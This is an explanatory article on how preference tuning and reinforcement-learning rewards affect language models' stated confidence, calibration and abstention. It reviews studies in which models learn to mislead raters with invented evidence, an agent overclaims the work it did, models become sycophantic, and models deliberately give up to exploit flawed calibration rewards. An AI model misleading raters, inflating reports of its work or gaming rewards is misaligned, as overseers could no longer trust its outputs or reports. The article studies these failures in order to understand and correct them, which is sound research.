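Raters can also see a response's length without checking anything. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters choose long responses disproportionately often and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew of this kind, as we would expect from the amplification example.

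Reward models can also learn to score longer responses higher. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between a standard reward model's scores and response length. The best correction the researchers compared reduced this only to 0.468. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better.

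*One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be short or long. It compares reward models' scores for concise correct answers, padded correct answers and wrong answers. An older reward model gave padded answers higher scores, but some of the newest ones overcorrected and gave them lower scores. We can therefore no longer assume that a current reward model favours length.

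Removing the bias towards length has a drawback, because people sometimes want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two corrections that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured length. It also argues that correcting for one superficial feature can shift the optimisation towards another. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the other features that can raise a score.

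These studies measure length and layout, not false claims of completeness. Extending their findings to such claims is an inference, but a fairly natural one. A rater who doesn't know all fifteen side effects of a drug can't tell that a neatly formatted "full list" of six leaves out nine. If the list looks finished, the rater may well prefer it to a shorter answer that admits to being partial.

### Reward models favour high stated confidence

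Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to stated confidence itself. They took responses from RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response, and added a line stating a confidence score from 0 to 10. They compared two copies of the same response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when the response was the worse of its pair.

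Human raters may not share this bias toward high confidence scores. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets generally contain no stated confidence scores, so the reward models had little chance to learn when a low score is appropriate. They may have learned to favor assured prose and extended that to high scores, or treated "Confidence: 2" as a sign of a poor answer. Either way, training against such a reward model gives a model an incentive to state high confidence.

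The researchers also compared two models before and after preference tuning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the untuned models gave confidence scores across much of the scale, while the tuned ones mostly gave scores near the top.

Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF harmed calibration, but their results for Llama3-8B are mixed. When that model answered without showing its reasoning, RLHF reduced the calibration error on four of six test sets. On CommonsenseQA, the error fell from 0.208 to 0.173. Accuracy also rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, which would by itself narrow the gap between a high stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

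The harm was clearer when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model's bias could affect the scores directly. The calibration error on CommonsenseQA then rose to 0.222. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this model got 10.5% right and had a calibration error of 0.895. The two figures add up to 1, as they would if the model gave itself 10 out of 10 on every problem.

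### Do models become more convincing without becoming more correct?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) examines whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and the researchers paid them more for correct judgements.

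For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena, and one built for the task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The last two columns show how often people approved wrong outputs on problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

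| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. After RLHF, the question-answering model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more believable invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so people relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

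*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a much-cited example of models learning to mislead people under ordinary training, but a later replication casts doubt on whether the training was ordinary. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received no passages at all, so it could not assess whether answers were correct, and the language model had no way to learn to answer correctly.

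A repeat of the training with the general reward model used full passages, a newer language model and written-out reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the passages cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting both models see the passage.

The replication also has gaps, since it covers only one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the study with human judges. The criticism applies less to the programming result because the code cut only about a third of those prompts, though ICLR Blogposts notes that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. According to the post, Wen and colleagues defended the restricted information as realistic because real raters often can't check a long source.

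The experiment is a fair test of what happens when the reward can't track correctness, and in that case the models learned to be persuasive. It doesn't show that RLHF makes models misleading by default. Wen and colleagues found that models misled people far less often when the training reward was true correctness.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Missing information matters even more for agents, because a rater may see the final report but little of what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses this case mathematically. A rater who can't observe everything has to reward what probably happened, given what they can see. Training then maximises the rater's estimate of the agent's performance instead of the performance itself.

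The review of 40 files from the start of this article illustrates the effect, using invented numbers. Suppose the rater values each file reviewed at one point but sees only the report. If the report claims all 40, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that this is true and a 10% chance that the agent opened only 25, so the report earns 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 25 = 38.5 points. An honest report of 25 files earns 25. Claiming all 40 earns 38.5 whether the agent opened all of them or only 25, so the reward does not favor doing the full review over lying about it.

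Lang and colleagues call the lie's effect deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent leads the rater to overestimate its work. They also describe a less obvious failure, overjustification, where the agent makes its work worse to correct the rater's underestimate. In the example, the agent that did read everything could paste long excerpts from every file to remove the rater's last doubts. This would gain it 1.5 points but leave the user with a bloated report to read. They prove, under certain assumptions, that an agent that maximises the rater's estimate must show at least one of these failures whenever it falls short of the truly best behaviour.

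The theorem concerns an optimum and doesn't establish how often real training reaches it. It suggests why padding and overclaiming could have the same source, and the problem is the same whether a person or another model grades an agent's work. A grader who also saw the log of opened files would value the false report at 25 points, which would remove the incentive to lie.

### Fine-tuning for sycophancy

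Raters also tend to reward sycophancy, or agreeing with what the user already believes. If a model learns to agree with false statements, its own probabilities might also become less accurate. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The reward was 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 extra for words that expressed certainty.

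Calibration didn't collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. Sahoo reports that the sycophantic model's error did not differ significantly from that of the original model (p = 0.38) or the ordinarily fine-tuned one (p = 0.41). After a standard correction, the error fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and was 0.060 for the original.

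The result isn't strong evidence that sycophancy training is harmless, either. Training lasted only 750 steps, and Qwen3-8B resisted the planted answers, correcting two out of three in a small check beforehand. The reward was also higher for hedging than for contradiction, which makes the incentive to sound sure less clear. Sahoo measured the probabilities the model computed for the answer options, not the confidence it expressed in words. A model could learn to flatter users in its text while those probabilities barely changed.

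### When preference data rewards honest doubt

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, confident answers earn a higher reward only if raters prefer them to hedged ones more often than not. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question wrong 70% of the time, and raters prefer the confident version unless they notice that it is wrong. If they catch only a fifth of the errors, they will reject the confident version 14% of the time and prefer it 86% of the time. If they had the answer key, they would prefer it only 30% of the time. Training would then amplify the preference for hedging, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the tuned model would hedge on almost all such questions.

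Some evidence suggests that instructions move raters this way. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked a response for specific errors and from people who hadn't. The scores from those who had checked tracked almost every type of error more closely. The gain is modest, since these same crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and properly paid raters. They also found that Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than other models at the same quality score, so raters don't always require an assertive tone.

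Developers can also repair the reward after collecting the ratings. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned reward models to give a higher reward to high confidence on responses that raters had chosen, and to low confidence on responses that raters had rejected. In Llama3-8B's CommonsenseQA test, this cut the calibration error from 0.222 to 0.121, with almost no change in accuracy. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

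$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence earns a bonus on a response that scores above average and a penalty on one that scores below. This reduced the error to 0.046.

Neither method needs an answer key, which makes them easier to apply, but both train the model to express confidence in answers that raters like, and raters can be wrong. The second method also gives a model that is 60% sure no incentive to say so, because its bonus is linear in $s$ and is therefore always highest at a confidence of 0 or 1.

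The most direct test would be to train one model on ratings from well-informed people and another on ordinary ratings, then compare how the two express doubt. None of these experiments included it. The closest evidence comes from the disputed question-answering task, where models became more accurate once the training process had access to the passage. Where an answer key exists, developers can leave out the raters and reward correct answers directly.

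## Does rewarding only correct answers make models overconfident, and does rewarding calibration fix it?

When answers are graded against a key, raters' preference for confident prose no longer matters, but a correct answer usually earns the same reward whether the model was certain or guessing. Models trained this way end up stating near-certainty about almost everything, though most were close to that before training. Adding a reward for stated confidence that matches accuracy can remove most of the calibration error on questions like those in training and about half of it on unfamiliar ones.

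### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of the experiments in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and an automatic check gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then measures how far each reward lies from the group's average:

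$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. $A_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a maths problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

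Suppose each response also ends with a stated confidence. The two correct responses end with 95% and 55%, but both have an advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces both statements equally. A wrong response gets −0.58 whether its stated confidence is 10% or 99%. Mehul Damani, a PhD student at MIT, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that this kind of training "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

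Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no direct incentive to express certainty. If its chance of being right is $p$, its expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence it states. Stated confidence can still rise as a side effect, because if confident responses are right a little more often, GRPO reinforces the confident wording along with the correct answers.

### Why probability piles up on one answer

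The reward does favour extremes in the probabilities that the model computes. Suppose that on a certain kind of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and the model can't tell which case it is facing. If it picks A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q ,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. A model whose probabilities matched the facts would pick A 60% of the time and average 0.52. A model that always picked A would average 0.6, so training favours giving A a probability of 100%, even though A is wrong 40% of the time.

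Supervised training on the same questions has a different optimum. Its average loss is $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. If the examples are representative, the model minimizes its loss by matching the true frequencies.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue more generally that a right-or-wrong reward makes models overconfident. Expected accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, so a model can maximize it by giving all the probability to one correct response. They conclude that every optimum has this form, but if a question has several correct responses, any split of the probability among them earns the full reward. Still, nothing in the reward keeps the probability spread out, and GRPO can only reinforce responses it samples, which are mostly the ones that were already likely.

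Near-certainty is fine when the answer is correct, but Ma and colleagues are concerned about new questions. A small change to a problem can change its answer completely while barely changing the model's probabilities, which leaves the model nearly certain of an answer that is now wrong.

### Did the training make calibration worse?

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, a US high-school maths competition. The model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied less between responses. Both changes fit the argument about concentration.

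The effect on calibration is less clear than the paper suggests. Across five maths test sets, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. The evidence for worse calibration is a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 in a second measure, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. Under the paper's formula, this measure cannot exceed the ordinary calibration error, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. Both measures fell for the confidence that the model stated in words.

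A better sign of damage is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. GRPO lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.609 to 0.532, so stated confidence gave almost no information about which answers were correct.

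Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared training methods more directly. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised examples, GRPO and direct preference optimisation, using the same data from seven tasks. On multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. On open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

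| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised examples | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but these averages show a slightly lower calibration error and an unchanged AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have left little reliability to lose. Supervised training corrected most of the miscalibration, but further GRPO on the same data did not.

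The GRPO model's confidence also tended toward extremes that didn't match its accuracy. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, into ten equal groups by confidence. In the GRPO model's fifth group, 44% of the answers were right but the average confidence was 1%. In its seventh group, 79% were right but the average confidence was 100%. The supervised model's confidence was closer to its accuracy in two similar groups, one 44% right with a confidence of 46% and the other 81% right with a confidence of 78%.

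The example of answers A and B predicts this result. The GRPO model was rewarded for correctly judging its own answers, so its best policy was to say "No" with certainty whenever an answer was more likely wrong than right, and "Yes" with certainty otherwise. Its confidence therefore moved to the nearer extreme, making it underconfident about some answers and overconfident about others.

Such extreme confidence is hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31% with the starting model, but from under 2% to over 83% with the supervised model. An operator could therefore use the threshold to control how often the supervised model searches.

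### Adding a score for confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and then a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2 ,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

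A correct answer earns $1 - (1-c)^2 = 2c - c^2$, and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p(2c - c^2) - (1-p)c^2 \;=\; 2pc - c^2 \;=\; p^2 - (c-p)^2 .$$

In the last form, any gap between $c$ and $p$ lowers the expected reward, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

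For example, a model that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.36 points on average if its stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.20 if its stated confidence is 100% or 20%. If more careful reasoning raised its chance of being right to 80%, it could average 0.64 with a stated confidence of 80%. Under the plain right-or-wrong reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.60 whatever its stated confidence.

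The first term of the reward, $z$, is essential because a model rewarded only on the Brier part could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier part alone, it learned to output empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

### When the reward pays for giving up

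The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, meaning rules that give the best expected score for reporting one's true probability. Another is the logarithmic score, and it seems natural to use that instead. A correct answer would then earn $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-c)$. Honest reporting is still best for any given answer, and it earns

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) .$$

At $p = 0.5$, this comes to 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. The model could earn 0 by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

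Giving the Brier term too much weight causes a similar problem. If the reward is $z - 2(c-z)^2$, an honest answer earns $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half and therefore less than the 0 that giving up always earns. The table shows what an honest answer earns under each reward.

| Chance of being right | RLCR reward | RLCR with a doubled Brier term | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
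| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The problem arises when a model expresses strong doubt about an answer that turns out to be right. Under the logarithmic score, a model that states 1% confidence receives about −3.6 if it is right and −0.01 if it is wrong, so it has an incentive to answer incorrectly. Under RLCR, the reward for a right answer is always at least as high as the reward for a wrong answer given with the same stated confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this condition preserves the incentive for accuracy.

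The logarithmic score's flaw appeared in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time. When trained with the Brier score, it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. The same failure did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. There, the logarithmic version performed only slightly worse than RLCR.

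### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two thirds of the questions, so that low confidence would often be justified. They then tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six datasets not used in this training, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and everyday knowledge.

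| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first two rows show that the base model was already badly overconfident before it was trained on correctness alone. After that training, almost all its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Its calibration error still fell on HotpotQA, the training task, because its accuracy there rose by 23 points, which brought it closer to the stated confidence. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence made the error larger, which a developer who checked calibration only on the training task would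 have missed.

RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half the error after correctness-only training but still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

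The averages also include a lucky result for the model trained on correctness alone. Its stated confidence was 85% to 100% everywhere, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method got roughly 90% right.

Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than from its prompt, which asks the model to write an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained on correctness alone, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error stayed at 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

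The results were broadly similar with other training data and models. In training on mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error on maths problems to 0.10, from 0.26 with the correctness reward, and on unfamiliar tasks to 0.25, from 0.49. RLCR also worked with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model from another family. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced the error on the training task by less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Changing only the reward

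RLCR and ordinary training differ in their prompts as well as their rewards, so the cleanest evidence comes from an experiment that compares many rewards under the same conditions. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model on the same questions with more than a dozen rewards. Their fullest comparison used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two versions of HotpotQA and two sets of maths problems, and they repeated parts of it with Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B.

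Each reward used one function of the model's stated confidence for correct answers and another for wrong ones. Some of these rewards give the model no incentive to fail on purpose, while others have the flaw that lets it earn more reward by giving up. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs missing and on the easiest group of problems from DeepMath-103K.

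| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Only the flawed rewards reduced accuracy. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The calculation predicts this pattern, because the model gains by giving up only when its chance of being correct is below 50%. Near the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, it also gave up on problems that the same model learned to solve under other rewards, and a model that stops trying early in training gets no more practice at solving them.

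Models didn't always learn to exploit the loophole. On BigMath, the other set of maths problems, the model trained only on correctness got 32.3% of the hardest problems right, so the doubled Brier term should have encouraged giving up. Accuracy with that reward was still 31.9%. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when models start to exploit such a reward.

They also tested whether the reward can push stated confidence in a chosen direction. Many rewards are highest on average when $c = p$ but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. RLCR's reward is symmetrical, since a model loses $(c-p)^2$ on average either way. Another of their rewards gives $c$ for a correct answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance is 60%, a model loses about 0.077 points on average by saying 80% and about 0.038 by saying 40%. A model that can't judge its chances precisely should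 therefore err on the low side under this reward.

The trained models mostly followed these incentives. Those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and average overconfidence fell as the rewards penalized it more heavily. This held across the models and datasets, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often produced badly formatted answers. But on the easy DeepMath problems, accuracy was only 33.1% with the most cautious reward, compared with 53.1% with the correctness-only reward, even though in theory the model has no incentive to fail deliberately.

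Naboulsi's study of fake citations could not show that incentives caused them because it didn't change the reward. Tan and colleagues studied stated confidence instead, and found that it changed when they changed the reward. Their models had only about two to four billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. But the experiment is strong evidence that a training objective can make a model overstate its confidence or correct that tendency.

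### Does calibration cost accuracy?

The derivation of RLCR's reward shows that accuracy and calibration don't conflict for a model that has reached the optimum, but they might still conflict during training. Ma and colleagues argue that they do, because training for either goal adjusts the same parameters. Correct responses tend to have higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, while calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. They prove that in this case the two gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model for each goal, partly oppose each other.

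However, the proof derives the calibration gradient with accuracy held fixed. Rising accuracy also closes the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the proof doesn't establish that RLCR's combined reward must have this conflict.

Their solution, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), trains the reasoning and answer separately from the stated confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on whether the answer is correct. The confidence tokens get a separate advantage based on how close the stated confidence is to a target. The target is a weighted average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct responses in its group. With equal weights, if six of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

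DCPO's confidence reward is the negative of the absolute distance from the target. Tan and colleagues point out that this isn't a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that couldn't tell its correct responses from its wrong ones would earn the most reward by stating 87.5% confidence, although its true chance of being right is 75%.

DCPO still outperformed RLCR in Ma and colleagues' tests. Averaged over the five maths sets, its accuracy was 60.8% and its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When they trained both parts of the response together, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the error rose to 0.258, which suggests that training them separately helped.

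Their evidence that RLCR harms accuracy is more mixed. On AIME 2024, RLCR got 32.8% right and GRPO got 40.0% when it also had to state a confidence. But the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. RLCR did better than GRPO on three of the other four sets, and the two methods' overall averages were within a point of each other. The drop in accuracy was clearer in programming, where RLCR solved 26.7% of the tasks in one version of LiveCodeBench and GRPO solved 32.0%.

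In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on a version of the same maths data and found no such loss of accuracy. On eight maths sets, accuracy was 64.2% with a correctness-only reward, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO. DCPO had a slightly lower calibration error than RLCR on maths and a slightly higher one on other subjects. This comparison suggests that a calibration reward doesn't have to reduce accuracy, though it can in some settings, and that separating accuracy from calibration in training isn't always necessary.

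### Models that almost never say "30%"

A reward can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. This is a problem for calibration training, because most models state high confidence almost every time. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before the models had any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. The researchers call this starting distribution the model's confidence prior.

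They prove that the push towards or away from a given confidence value is proportional to how often the model states that value. In symbols, if the model states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient for that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected calibration reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the model's current average.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model gives its confidence as 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and as 30% in the remaining one. Giving 30% would score about 0.42 points higher, but the gradient towards 30% is only 0.01 × 0.418, or about 0.004. If the model gave the two figures equally often, the gradient would be about 0.106, some 25 times as large. There is also a 92% chance that none of the responses in a group of eight gives 30%, in which case the model can't learn from that group through GRPO that 30% scores higher.

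When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its confidence values stayed concentrated on a few high numbers. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They report that RLCR lowered calibration error during training without improving AUROC. In their final tests on mathematics, though, AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the starting model. RLCR therefore seems to help less, but still help, when a model starts out giving only a few high confidence values. This may also explain why Damani and colleagues got a smaller improvement on the training task from Qwen3-8B than from the Qwen2.5 base model, although they didn't test this.

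Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 responses from the model and give each one a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.7 for the correct responses and 0.2 for the wrong ones, which averages to the success rate of 0.4. They then select responses so that each target value appears equally often. The model learns to state the target for every selected response, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

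Starting RLCR from this model cut the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly on both. The other four methods tested, including DCPO, also improved. CalibSFT alone left an error of 0.255 on other subjects and worsened AUROC there, so the supervised round was not a substitute for the calibration reward.

The same study provides a second measurement of the effect of correctness-only training, which matches Damani and colleagues' result. Calibration error fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on mathematics, the training subject, where accuracy improved. It rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on other subjects, where accuracy fell slightly. Both studies support the claim that the models were already overconfident before this training, and that rewarding only correct answers left the overconfidence uncorrected and made it somewhat worse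 outside the training subject.

### Open-ended questions

The unfamiliar questions in these experiments covered new subjects, but nearly all of them still had one short answer that a program or another model could mark right or wrong. A request to explain a diagnosis or compare two pension plans has no single $z$ to put into the reward. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. They also describe LoVeC, a 2026 method for longer texts in which the model attaches a confidence score to every sentence and receives a logarithmic reward based on whether a judge considers the sentence factually correct. The judge's mistakes therefore affect the reward, and a judge that can't check the facts may favour assured prose, as the raters in preference tuning do.

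Most of these methods also train a model to write a number after its answer, but people using an assistant usually read prose. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran the closest test of ordinary language, in which models said "low", "medium" or "high" instead of giving a number. With RLCR, the calibration error was 0.177 on mathematics and 0.241 on other subjects, and CalibSFT reduced it to 0.159 and 0.203. The reduction is encouraging, but choosing one of three labels when asked is much easier than deciding, unprompted, which claims in a long answer need a "probably".

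Scoring claims one by one also can't correct a false impression of completeness. If a model gives an incomplete list of side effects under the heading "full list," it could still earn the full calibration reward on every item unless the judge also scored the heading as a claim.

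## What happens when models are trained to abstain, refuse or hedge?

A calibration reward teaches a model to state its confidence in an answer as a number. Developers can also train a model to withhold answers it would probably get wrong, either by showing it examples of "I don't know" or by rewarding that reply more than a wrong answer. Both methods greatly reduce false answers to short factual questions, but they also make models withhold some answers they would have gotten right. Ordinary training in reasoning tends to make models abstain less often.

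### Learning from examples of "I don't know"

Ordinary supervised training shows a model a firm answer to every question, including questions about facts it never learned. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that this teaches the model to guess. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in the training set and compare its replies with the answer key.
2. Sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
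3. After the correct answer to each question, add a line asking whether the model is sure. The reply is "I am sure" for questions it got right and "I am unsure" for the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples in the usual way.

For a question the model missed, the training example still contains the right answer, followed by "I am unsure", so this version teaches the model to hedge. A variant teaches it to abstain by replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

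Another variant needs no answer key. It asks each question ten times and measures how much the answers vary, using their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the ten replies that gave answer $j$. If all ten agree, $u$ is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure".

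R-Tuning's benefits were uneven. The researchers scored how well each model's confidence ranked its correct answers above its wrong ones, with 100 as the best score. On familiar subjects from the MMLU exam questions, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On familiar kinds of question from ParaRel, a set of simple facts, it scored 94.4 after R-Tuning and 94.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. On unfamiliar ParaRel questions, LLaMA-7B scored slightly lower after R-Tuning (74.6) than after ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

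Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, simplified the version without labels. They let the model answer each question once and averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in its answer. They then trained it to say "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to give its own original answer, right or wrong, to the rest. They tested six models with one to eight billion parameters and compared this method with a version that used an answer key to choose the questions for abstention.

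| Model | Wrong answers, untrained | Wrong answers, trained with key | Wrong answers, trained without key | Questions answered, trained without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
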